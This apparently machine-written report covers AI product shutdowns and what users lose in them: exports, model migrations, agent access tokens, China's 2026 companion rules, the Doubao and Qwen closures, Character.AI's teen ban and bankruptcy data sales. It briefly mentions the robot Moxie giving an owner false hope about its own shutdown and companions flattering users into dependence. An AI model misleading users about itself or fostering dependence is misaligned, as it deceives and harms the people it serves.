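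The terms were much worse for owners in Brazil, China, the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Their service ended on 5 December 2025, and they had until 19 December to download their transcripts before Limitless deleted their accounts. Siroker did not mention refunds for them. Limitless also ended Rewind, an older Mac app that recorded the text on a user's screen and the sound from their speakers so that they could search it later. 9to5Mac reported that Rewind users got two weeks' notice. People who used Rewind as a memory aid had to find another way to keep track of their work.

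### Tools for health and everyday help

Woebot was a chatbot that guided people through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Some users got it through a health provider. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) describes a partnership with Akron Children's, an Ohio hospital group, whose clinicians recommended the app to teenagers with signs of depression or anxiety. Another provider, Virtua Health, offered it to adults who were waiting for an appointment or already receiving therapy in person. For someone on a waiting list, the app may have been the only regular help available.

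By 28 April 2025, Woebot Health had emailed users that its app would close on 30 June, which gave them about nine weeks to download their conversations. The company said it would anonymise all account data after 31 July.

The founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025) that the closure was due to the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This was already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA also had not issued guidance on testing products built on large language models, so the company could not be sure what evidence it would need. This is the founder's own explanation, and it is partly commercial, because a company that expected enough revenue might have paid for authorisation. Woebot Health stayed open, with nine people working on a new product that would not need FDA approval.

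A smaller withdrawal two years earlier shows how an institution can help users who lose access to a product. Racing Welfare (2023), a British charity for people who work in horse racing, ended its users' access to Woebot on 24 April 2023. It arranged for them to be emailed on 5 April and reminded two weeks later. They could download a transcript of only their own side of the conversations, so it would omit the questions they had been answering. More usefully, they could talk to a trained counsellor through the charity's own app.

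Users can also find it hard to recover their records when a service closes to them but continues for other customers. Abridge withdrew an app that patients used to record medical conversations, but kept its app for clinicians. Patients who asked for their recordings would receive them within ten business days, and those who wanted them deleted had to email the company by 31 December 2025.

Pi, a free personal assistant from Inflection AI, changed more slowly. In March 2024 two of the company's three founders left to start a consumer AI division at Microsoft, and other employees followed. In *The new Inflection* (2024), the company promised "no immediate changes to the service" and no change to its privacy policies. But it was shifting towards business customers, and in August it announced a limit on free users' messages.

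Sean White, Inflection's new chief executive, told Axios that the limit on Pi was meant for people who sent many messages a minute for hours at a time (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024). Until shortly before, Inflection had been considering withdrawing the consumer version. It kept Pi running, and Chorus (2026), a competitor, lists it as still available on the web and in phone apps, but no longer through WhatsApp, Telegram or text message.

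Users did not lose their records. In *The Future of Pi*, White announced that they could immediately export their conversations as searchable text in a documented format. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that worked with Inflection on the export, wrote in *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) that other services had no structured way to import them. It wanted other AI companies to agree on a common format. Until they did, a user could give the text to another chatbot as background, but could not simply carry on in a new account.

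### A coding tool loses its supplier

Windsurf is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several companies. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the capacity it had been selling to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to the *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) on the website of Cognition, Windsurf's later owner.

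Windsurf's free and trial users lost direct access to these models. They could still use Claude by supplying their own API key, a code used to identify customers and bill them for each request. Paying users kept access through Windsurf's other suppliers but were warned of possible shortages. Windsurf announced no refunds, but it cut the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. On 16 July, paying users regained direct access to Claude with the newer Sonnet 4.

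Windsurf's users could keep working in the tool with another model, so they didn't need to export anything. They lost access because of a deal they had no part in. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025) links Anthropic's decision to reports that OpenAI, its main rival, planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

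Governments can also interrupt access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its latest models, Anthropic suspended customers' access to them after a US government order, according to a briefing published alongside The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. The order concerned access by foreign nationals. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one commentator warned that such restrictions could split teams with foreign staff and delay fixes for security flaws.

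### What breaks when a business changes models

A business that builds on another company's model sends it requests through an API. Each request names a model and contains a prompt, settings and, for an agent, a list of tools the model may use. The business's software then reads the reply, which often has to follow a fixed format. Replacing the model can cause problems at any of these points.

A model's name may refer to a fixed snapshot, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, or always to the latest version, as chatgpt-4o-latest did. A snapshot is meant to behave consistently until the provider retires it, after which every request fails. A name that points to the latest version keeps working, but the model behind it can change overnight. Providers also update hosted models without announcing a new version, as Chishti (2026) notes in *Test Before You Deploy*. Service can also get worse by accident.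 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that recent problems with its coding tool, Claude Code, had "specific technical causes" and that it had released fixes.

Prompts cause trouble when a model is replaced because developers have tuned them to the old one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that has more than a dozen AI products and has to change models roughly once a year. A new model may look worse than it is when tested with the old prompt, so the company has to adapt the prompt to compare the models fairly. At the software firm Tursio, the first change of model took a couple of months. *Prompt Migration* (2025) explains how the firm reduced this to a couple of weeks. Its developers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat this until every task passes, then check the rest of the existing workload.

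A new model can stop existing software from working by changing the format of its replies, even if the content is still correct. For example, a program that expects an amount as "40.00" might reject "forty dollars". *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) considers this kind of failure more likely than a decline in reasoning, and easier to detect automatically. It therefore recommends treating the output format as a fixed contract.

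An agent's mistakes are harder to test for because they may involve a series of actions. A new model might call a different tool, skip a check or repeat a step. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that running the agent again rarely reproduces a failure, since the model's output varies and the information it looks up may have changed. Its method records every step, then runs the new code at selected points and replays the rest from the recording. In a test on six recorded failures, full replay reproduced each one identically 20 times.

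A developer can use this method to check a correction without issuing real refunds or deleting real files. It is less suited to testing a new model, which may request information that the old one never requested and that the recording therefore doesn't contain.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests whenever the provider or the model version changes. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and increased bias, but don't require the new model to produce the same words.

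### How often a newer model does worse

A new model can score higher on average than the old one and still do worse on some tasks. If it improves on 15% of tasks and gets worse on 8%, its overall score rises by seven percentage points, but a business that depends on the 8% is worse off.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how three upgrades between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol affected answers to individual questions. They gave each model 900 questions in advanced science, olympiad mathematics and following instructions, and asked each question 50 times to allow for chance. Every upgrade made some answers reliably better and others reliably worse on all three kinds of question. Even where the overall score rose, up to 8.3% of questions got reliably worse answers. The questions came from public tests, so the rate could be higher or lower for a business's own tasks.

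The rate also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used models to judge how relevant search results were. In a move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, the rate of regressions, meaning cases that the old model judged correctly and the new one got wrong, was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A company therefore can't rely on someone else's test of the same two models.

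Many developers do not replace an AI model until after it has been shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it.

Two researchers read a sample of these late changes and classed 40% of the genuine ones as repairs to a working service, 45% as planned changes and most of the rest as tidying. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about a third of all the changes were late repairs. Kim's search terms may have raised this figure, because they included an error message that developers see when a model is unavailable. But the search could not find products that nobody repaired.

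Some products failed without anyone noticing. When one app lost its model, it identified every dog as a golden retriever. About 8% of the genuine changes in the sample involved such silent failures, in which the software returned an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer instead of reporting the error.

Kim also examined whether longer notice helps. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a late change depend on the length of notice as follows:

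log(odds of a late change) = constant − 1.36 × log(days of notice)

Doubling the notice therefore cuts the odds of a late change by about 61% (2^−1.36 ≈ 0.39). However, much of this pattern seems to come from one case. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, in August 2026, and only about 14% of changes were late. Developers had to rewrite their software to leave it, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead. Between 79% and 98% of changes were late for models with two to four months' notice, compared with 59% to 97% for models with six to eight months' notice. A year's notice probably helps a great deal, but these figures are weak evidence that six months is much better than two.

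When a business switched models, the median change added six lines of code to a product that only sent prompts, 63 to one that used tools or agents, and 693 to one built on a model the business had trained further. In 94% of cases, developers had to edit the program's source code and not just a settings file. Only 11% of changes added any check on the results, so most businesses appear to have switched models without building a way to find out which tasks had got worse.

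### What an agent holds, and who has to take it back

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot when it is shut down or sold, because it has permission to act for its user. Chorus, for example, advertises agents that each run on an always-on cloud computer and can send email, edit documents and carry out scheduled jobs while the user is away. An agent like this may hold passwords, payment details and information about people who have never used it.

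Access tokens are easy to overlook. When someone connects an agent to an email account, the email provider usually issues a token, a string of characters that lets the agent's company use the account within set limits without knowing the password. Deleting the agent's app or changing the password does not necessarily cancel the token. Unless it expires first, the user or the company has to ask the email provider to revoke it. If the company closes without revoking its tokens, anyone who later obtains its database might be able to read users' email.

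No closure described above involved all of these powers. The steps in the table follow from how each one works.

| What the agent holds | What can go wrong | What to do at closure | What to do at a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and open logins | Someone else signs in as the user | The user changes passwords and ends open sessions; the company deletes its copies | The user decides whether to give the buyer access |
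| Access tokens | They keep working after the app closes | The company revokes them; the user checks the list of connected apps in each account | The seller revokes them and the user reconnects under the buyer's name |
| The user's own API key | The user pays for someone else's requests | The user cancels the key with the supplier | The user cancels it and issues a new one if needed |
| Scheduled tasks | They stop unnoticed, or run twice | The company lists them with their next dates | The buyer starts them only after the seller has stopped |
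| Payment authority | Purchases or subscriptions continue | The company cancels it and lists unfinished orders | The user approves it again, with a spending limit |
| Memory of other people | Their private details reach a stranger | The company deletes it after any lawful export | The seller removes what the buyer does not need |

A company shutting down an agent should first stop it from accepting new tasks, then finish or cancel the ones in progress and give users their records. After that, it should revoke the agent's access and delete its own copies of the records. If it revokes access too early, the agent might cancel an old insurance policy and be unable to buy the new one. If it turns off the servers and dismisses its staff first, nobody may be left to revoke the agent's access. Moxie's maker warned owners that it would have no staff to answer questions, and a failed agent company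 could be in the same position.

When an agent is sold, the seller's and buyer's copies could both be active for a time, and a monthly payment could go out twice. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* offers a procedure to prevent this. If the whole company is sold, the tokens that give the agent access to users' accounts may keep working without any new request for permission, although users agreed to connect those accounts when someone else owned the company.

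The person who set up an agent for a business may no longer work there. Kim describes retirement notices that went to a contractor's account because the contractor created the API key, so the business learned about the retirement only when its software failed. A warning about an agent's access could go to the wrong person in the same way. Businesses can avoid this by using a shared account and keeping a list of what each agent can access.

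Other people whose information an agent stores have even less control than its user. When Meta bought Limitless, a Pendant owner could export or delete recordings, but a colleague whose voice was in them had no account and could do neither. An agent that handles email holds similar information about everyone who writes to its user.

Replacing an agent's model requires care even when the company and the permissions the user granted stay the same. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $500, the new model can do so from its first request, although the user has reason to trust only the old one. A regression that would give a chatbot's user a wrong answer could cause an agent to send money to the wrong person. The provider can limit this risk by having the new model suggest actions for a person to approve until it has handled enough real cases correctly.

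Providers may also stop an agent from doing some tasks while keeping the rest of the product. In March 2026 OpenAI moved ChatGPT's shopping service towards browsing and away from handling purchases, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Users keep their accounts and conversations after a change like this, so they may not think to check for unfinished orders or remove a stored card.

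## What happens when a service is closed to protect its users?

A provider that closes or restricts an AI companion for safety reasons can protect some users and distress others, or protect and distress the same person. Half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected happened for safety or regulatory reasons, and in five of those 15 the provider completely withdrew a service, character or model. The collection ends in May 2026, two months before several of China's largest technology companies closed their AI companion features as new national rules took effect.

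### What China's rules forbid and require

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI, in force from 15 July. They cover services in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt only if they involve no such interaction.

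シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation of the interim rules on human-like AI services, shows that the rules allow AI companions for adults. They forbid content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. Providers also may not pander to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. Minors may not have a virtual partner or relative at all, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service.

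Providers must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. If someone shows extreme emotion, the service must send calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If a life is clearly in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must assess their own safety and report to the provincial regulator. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

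The rules require much less of a provider that closes. It must tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, publish a notice promptly. The rules set no minimum notice period, so one day's warning might be enough. Under another article, providers must define safety requirements for every stage of a service's life, including termination, but they can decide what those requirements are.

Users have a right to copy and delete their chat history, which should help them before a closure. However, the rules do not require a bulk export or a usable format, or set how long copies must stay available after the closure. The crisis duties apply while a company is providing the service, so it has no explicit duty to check on distressed users once it stops. It also does not have to offer refunds, move characters elsewhere or arrange support. A provider that discovers a serious safety risk must respond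 with measures such as restricting functions or stopping the service, but the article that sets this duty does not mention a transition.

Even these exit duties may not have covered the best-known closures, because they took effect on 15 July, the same day one major app closed its characters and five days after another closed most of its own.

### How Doubao and Qwen closed their characters

Those apps were ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, general assistants with hundreds of millions of monthly users between them. Both let people create what the apps call agents, which were often characters with a fixed persona and tone, such as a tutor or a boyfriend, rather than software that acts on a user's behalf. The table combines the dates from Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, with the advice to users from 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026).

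| | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | 3 July | 4 July |
| End of human-like and user-made characters | 15 July | 10 July |
| End of all other agents | 15 July | 15 July |
| Old conversations | Users could view and save them until 15 October | No access after the closure |
| How to save them | Screenshots or sharing as text | Copying, screenshots or export before the closure |
| Stated reason | "Product function adjustments" | Upgrades and maintenance |

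Users of Qwen's human-like characters had six days' notice of the closure, although some reports describe it as immediate. Users had no time after the closure to retrieve their conversations.

During Doubao's three months, users could read and save old conversations but could no longer talk to their characters. ByteDance directed them to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could create new characters. 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), a report from the Chinese business press, says some data could move to Maoxiang, but not the memory of past conversations. Doubao had no button to export everything, so one woman, who thought she had tens of thousands of messages, would have had to scroll through and tick them one by one.

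Neither company named the new rules in its stated reason, but a ByteDance employee quoted by 虎嗅网 called them the immediate cause. Doubao's users had made so many different characters that the company could not review them as the rules required. ByteDance removed ordinary tools along with the companions because some people had turned even a tool for practising spoken language into a romantic partner. The employee described closure as the cheapest way to avoid the risk.

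The companies may also have wanted to save money. An industry observer cited in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) said they could also cut spending on a business with limited commercial prospects. Shanghai's internet regulator had already announced in late June that a campaign had removed more than 14,000 agents for violations, according to 羊城晚报.

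Other companion apps stayed open under the same rules. MiniMax, which runs Xingye, said it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes. ByteDance itself kept Maoxiang running. A lawyer quoted by 虎嗅网 considered separating companions from general assistants the cleanest solution, because one set of safety controls cannot easily serve both. The rules therefore made closure attractive to the largest apps, but not unavoidable.

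### How users reacted, and what happened after 15 October

*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, and she never said goodbye. She compared the loss to parents forcing a couple apart. Other users deleted the apps in protest or joined a campaign to phone the companies and the authorities. Some distrusted the government and suspected that it wanted women to have real partners and more children, though their suspicion doesn't show that it did.

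A woman in Tianjin who had not been looking for a partner told Sixth Tone (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*) that she used her characters to develop stories. She had heard about the rules in May but assumed that Doubao's agents would remain available. She tried Maoxiang but gave up because it had advertisements and its characters easily slipped out of their roles.

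Another user, surnamed Chen, had modelled a character on her former boyfriend and uploaded recordings of his voice. She and the character exchanged more than 35,000 messages, and she came to see her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past. She was surely the kind of user the rules were meant to protect. Yet her dependence continued, at least at first, after Doubao closed the character. She joined a users' rights group, tried Maoxiang and then paid to have her former boyfriend recreated on another platform.

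Free use of Maoxiang was also limited. One user told 虎嗅网 that her "energy" ran out after 15 to 20 minutes, and she then had to wait, watch an advertisement or pay 25 yuan a month. For someone trying to rebuild a companion, the official replacement was therefore worse than the original service, which had been free.

ByteDance had told users that after 15 October they would no longer be able to view or recover their conversations in Doubao, and that it would handle the data under its privacy policy. Several reports called this permanent deletion, which goes further than the notice, and it is unclear whether ByteDance kept copies after removing the conversations from the app. On the day of the deadline, 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) reported that people who had rebuilt their characters on Maoxiang or elsewhere found differences in voice, reasoning and memory. It is not known how many users saved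 their conversations in time.

### Character.AI and the under-18s

Character.AI's restriction was narrower, ending only open-ended chat for users under 18. The company announced it in October 2025, when it was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. It had already introduced a version for teenagers that limited romantic and mature conversations. The new restriction would take full effect by late November. Until then, the company would limit under-18s to two hours of chat a day at first and lower that limit over the following weeks. It planned to let teenagers make things such as videos and stories with characters instead.

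This ending was gradual, but it began much more abruptly for some teenagers than for others. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers using the service for as long as seven hours a day. The first limit suddenly took away most of their time with the characters. 虎嗅网 puts average use across all ages at 75 to 80 minutes a day, and a teenager with average habits would have noticed little change until the limit fell below that level. A limit set as a share of each person's usual time would have reduced everyone's use from the start, but it would have left heavy users with more hours on a service the company considered unsuitable for them.

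*"Death" of a Chatbot* calls the ban "a much-needed intervention" but reports that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". It also found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed an ending for its users. A video tool gives teenagers something else to do in the app, but does not help them part with a character they have confided in for a year.

There is little evidence about what teenagers did after the ban, but some probably stayed. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI's age restrictions as weakly enforced and easy to avoid with a false date of birth, and says that, anecdotally, young people still got in. Teenagers who do this may be worse off than before the ban, because the service treats them as adults and no longer applies its protections for teenagers.

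Others may have moved to other services. To study teenagers' overreliance on companions, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* drew quotations from 2,254 posts on Character.AI's main Reddit forum. It also used 329 posts from the forum of Janitor AI, a service known for allowing sexual role-play, and 39 from a forum called CharacterAIrunaways. The discussion therefore extended well beyond Character.AI, but this isn't evidence that the ban caused anyone to move, since the posts may predate it and one person can use several services at once. Finding out would require a study that followed the same teenagers from before the ban until months after it.

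### Founders who closed their own chatbots

Some founders have shut down a chatbot because they thought it was unsafe, without being ordered to. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes how Luke Whiting and Max Ockner used Anthropic's Claude model to create AI characters on Instagram, including a maths tutor, a financial adviser and a life coach. The most promising was a tarot reader called Iris Winter. Anyone could send the characters a certain number of messages for free, then received a link to pay a few dollars to continue.

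The founders, Whiting and Ockner, had meant the bot to be entertaining, but as thousands of messages arrived, they found that a significant number of users were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, and others expressed thoughts of self-harm. A small group talked to the bot incessantly. Users had to pay to continue, so those who relied on the bot most were also likely to be its best customers. Keeping it running could have meant taking money from people in crisis, and the founders shut it down.

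Do and colleagues also classify the closure of Yara AI, a mental-health chatbot, as a decision based on the company's own judgement of safety. Such a decision can be sound even though a founder has an obvious interest in presenting a closure as responsible. A two-person business has no clinical staff to take over when a user mentions suicide, and improving the chatbot's prompt would not fix that.

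Unlike a commercial shutdown, this kind of closure suggests that some users may already be in danger. The more convincing the founders' reason for closing, the more likely this is, and these users are about to lose something they talk to every day. A small company may be able to do little more than message them the number of a crisis line, but it should do so before it turns off the bot, because it may have no way of reaching them afterwards.

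### The case for fast removal

If a product is dangerous, every additional week it stays open exposes users to the danger. Advance notice of the closure can increase that danger, because users are likely to be more upset once they know the end is coming, and many will discuss it with the companion itself. The provider would then rely on a system it considers unsafe to handle some of its hardest conversations yet. GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize a teenager's crisis in tests, and the robot Moxie gave an owner false hope about its own shutdown.

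A long notice period can also deepen a user's attachment. Before Doubao's closure, a postgraduate student surnamed Li spent the last day revisiting shared memories with Scaramouche, a character based on a video game. She told Sixth Tone that this was not a farewell, and she promised the character that she would find him again. She then searched other platforms for traces of him and was disappointed each time. Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, argues that companions that always tell users what they want to hear eventually make them lonelier. On that view, a few more weeks of the same conversations would not help users.

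The same chatbot reply can comfort a user and fail to protect them. 虎嗅网 interviewed Ruirui, a student about to start her last year of high school, who has a condition affecting her legs and had been treated badly by classmates because of it. Her AI character's basic instruction was never to look down on her. When she mentioned her legs, it described pushing her along on a trip abroad and watching the sunset, rather than repeatedly urging her to go to hospital. The chats gave her some comfort. She said that life kept flattening her, but for a short while she could play the part of a round cheese ball. A regulator might see the same replies as a failure to send a young person to a doctor.

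### The case for tapering

The argument against closure is that people who rely on a companion still need support after it closes. Ruirui turned to hers late at night when she felt low and had nobody to talk to. A rule that removes the character does not provide a friend or counsellor in its place. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters, and that other people need to acknowledge users' distress before they can recover.

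Two studies give this argument some support. On Reddit, loneliness rose more after disruptions in which companies offered no practical help, and in a small experiment, people felt less loss if they were warned. But neither study compared a fast safety closure with a slow one.

Whether to close a service suddenly or gradually depends on how much harm the product does each week and how much harm a gradual closure would prevent. For example, an AI companion might contribute to two serious incidents a week, and closing it suddenly might cause five more incidents than closing it gradually.

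- A two-week taper allows four incidents and prevents five, so it is slightly better than closing at once.
- A four-week taper allows eight and prevents five, so it is worse.

These figures are invented, and a real provider would not know either number with any confidence. But they show why a taper that is right for a mostly harmless companion could be wrong for one that encourages self-harm. Reducing the weekly risk during the taper, for example by adding human review, would allow a longer taper.

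A provider can also stop new replies quickly, since the danger comes mainly from them, and leave old conversations available for months. Doubao did roughly this, although the lack of a bulk export made the three months of access much less useful. A company could also close to new users immediately, since they have nothing to lose yet, and offer existing users human support before their access ends. Rereading old messages may harm some people further, but the case for withholding them is weaker than the case for stopping new replies.

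### Where displaced users go

Closing a dangerous service protects people less if they move to a worse one. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share *p* of users move, and the new service is *k* times as risky as the old one, the harm that remains is

remaining harm = *p* × *k* × original harm

If 40% of users move to a service that is twice as risky, 80% of the original harm remains. If the new service is three times as risky, harm rises to 120% of the original level, so the closure has made things worse. The formula ignores any distress from the closure itself and assumes that people who stop using companions are safe. Nobody has reliable values for *p* or *k* in the cases described here.

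There is good evidence that some users move to other services. After Replika removed erotic role-play, many people went to Soulmate. Chinese users uploaded their chat histories to other apps to revive their partners, according to Fu. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found that comparing companion apps and moving between them were distinct topics across several forums. In one post, a Character.AI user who had tried the rival app Chai called the first conversation there "horrible" because the character claimed to be a paedophile. The user did not mention a restriction as the reason for trying Chai.

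Moving to another service does not always weaken a user's safeguards. Maoxiang, the replacement that ByteDance recommended, must follow the same Chinese rules as any other companion app. But people who rebuild a companion through an API can lose the app's age checks, usage reminders and crisis responses, and keep only the limits trained into the model and the supplier's own controls. If they run a model at home, they lose the supplier's controls too, and no company can see that a user is in trouble. Yuan and colleagues found Chinese users recommending both routes to each other during the restrictions of 2026, although many people cannot run a model at home.

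Companies can also shift to other markets. 虎嗅网 describes Chinese developers who build companion apps for foreign markets, often with sexual content that they could not offer at home. One technology executive who studied several of these businesses concluded that companies should sell plain tools in China and companionship abroad. PolyBuzz, a Chinese-made app that has succeeded overseas, is marketed as free, private and unrestricted, with more than 20 million characters. Strict rules in one country may therefore protect users there while developers put more effort into less guarded products for people elsewhere.

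## Can a buyer take over users' private conversations?

In the United States, the buyer of an AI product can usually take over its users' conversations if the seller's privacy policy allowed for a sale or a bankruptcy court approves one. A companion app is hard to sell without these conversations, because most of what a companion remembers is stored chats. A buyer that got only the software would have to offer users companions that had lost most of their memory. But users may have told a companion about an illness, an affair or thoughts of suicide when a different company ran the app. The sale of Character.AI, which a judge is due to consider on 7 and 8 December 2026, raises both problems on a large scale.

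### The test in US bankruptcy law

A company that files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 can keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets it sell assets outside the normal course of business if the court approves, and the proceeds help to pay its creditors. Customer data is one of those assets. Since 2005, section 363(b)(1), which *The Increasing Need for Consumer Privacy Ombudsmen* quotes, has restricted its sale. A court has to work through four questions:

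1. Did the company tell customers that it had a policy against transferring their personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties? If not, the restriction does not apply.
2. Was that policy in effect on the day the bankruptcy case began? If not, the restriction does not apply either.
3. Is the proposed sale consistent with the policy? If so, the restriction does not prevent it.
4. If the sale is inconsistent with the policy, would it break any other law? The court can approve it only after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman and a hearing. It must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown a violation.

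The wording of the last step favours the seller, because opponents have to show that the sale would break the law. A judge who is unsure whether it would can still approve it.

A consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the court on whether a sale would break the promises made to users (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, must appoint the ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman can tell the court what customers could lose or gain and suggest less harmful alternatives, but the judge decides whether to approve the sale.

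The court looks at the version of the policy in effect on the filing date, so a company cannot make a sale easier by rewriting its policy after it files for bankruptcy. But it can rewrite the policy a few months before filing, when it already knows that it may have to sell. The FTC still expects the company to honour earlier promises about data it already holds. A bankruptcy judge can take that into account under the fourth question, but only if the case reaches that question.

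The law's definition of personally identifiable information is also old-fashioned. It lists names, home and email addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card numbers. Other information counts only if it is linked to one of these and would allow someone to identify or contact the person. A chat history attached to an email address may qualify, but a seller could argue that the same text without the account details does not. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that months of detailed chats can identify a person even after names are removed.

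### Toysmart and 23andMe

The restriction grew out of the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney. Toysmart had promised never to share customers' personal information with third parties. In 2000, after closing, it offered to sell its customer records, including children's names and birth dates. The FTC sued Toysmart for deceiving customers, and the two settled that July.

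Under the settlement, Toysmart could sell the records only together with its whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that would follow the old privacy policy. The buyer would need customers' consent before applying any significant policy change to existing records. If no suitable buyer appeared within a year, Toysmart had to delete the records. The bankruptcy judge declined to approve these limits before there was a buyer, and the records were never sold. In early 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have them destroyed. The settlement still distinguished between selling customer data on its own and selling it as part of a working business to a buyer who would keep the company's promises.

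The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Its policy explicitly allowed the sale of personal information in a bankruptcy and provided that the policy would still apply afterwards. Even so, the ombudsman, Neil Richards, could not conclude "with certainty" that the sale was consistent with the company's privacy policies (MLex, *23andMe ombudsman says sale of data could violate privacy policy, other laws*, 2025). His report ran to more than 200 pages (Loeb & Loeb, *23andMe Bankruptcy*, 2025).

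In June 2025 the court approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policies, including customers' right to delete their genetic data and withdraw from research. It also agreed to email customers before the sale closed, set up a privacy advisory board and limit transfers of genetic data to any later owner. A court can therefore approve a sale despite an ombudsman's doubts, although those doubts can strengthen the case for conditions like these.

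### Sales outside bankruptcy and in Europe

A solvent American company can transfer the same data with much less scrutiny. No judge has to approve the deal, no ombudsman reviews it, and users and states get no hearing at which to object. The FTC can enforce earlier promises, as it warned Facebook and WhatsApp, but it usually has to find out about a breach first. Users may learn of the buyer only when it asks them to accept new terms, as owners of the Limitless Pendant did after Meta bought its maker.

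Bradley, a legal scholar who studies sales of consumer data, argues that fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation may stop healthy firms from exploiting private information, but matters less to a company in financial trouble. That is a good reason for extra checks in bankruptcy, yet the ombudsman rule applies to only some bankruptcies. Nearly every online privacy policy now reserves the right to transfer data in a sale, so a company can argue that it never had a policy against doing so and that the rule therefore doesn't apply.

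Where ombudsmen have been appointed, their reports cover sales of information about hundreds of millions of people. Bradley treats these reports as a source of privacy law. The United States has no comprehensive privacy law, and it is often unclear what a business may do with consumer data.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the seller is bankrupt. In an asset sale, the buyer becomes a new controller (a company that decides why and how personal data is used) and needs its own legal basis for using the data. It may have one for the account details of people who keep using the service. But information about health, religion or a person's sex life, which is common in companion chats, has stronger protection, and the buyer would often need explicit consent to use it. The buyer must also tell people its identity and how it will use their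 data, generally within a month. In many cases, people can have their data erased.

These rules give users stronger rights than section 363 does, but they do not require a court to approve a transfer in advance. Buying a company's shares normally leaves the data controller unchanged. The GDPR also covers American companies that offer services to people in the EU, so Character.AI's European users have these rights. Jones argues that European authorities should examine any transfer of their data, or of models trained on it.

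### What Character.AI had told its users

Character.AI updated its privacy policy on 1 July 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In an objection dated 27 October, the US Trustee noted that the company was apparently trying to sell its assets when it made the update. The Trustee wanted the company to explain whether earlier versions had mentioned such transfers and how it had told users about the changes. Under the bankruptcy test, only the July version counts, but anyone who stopped using the service before July may never have seen it.

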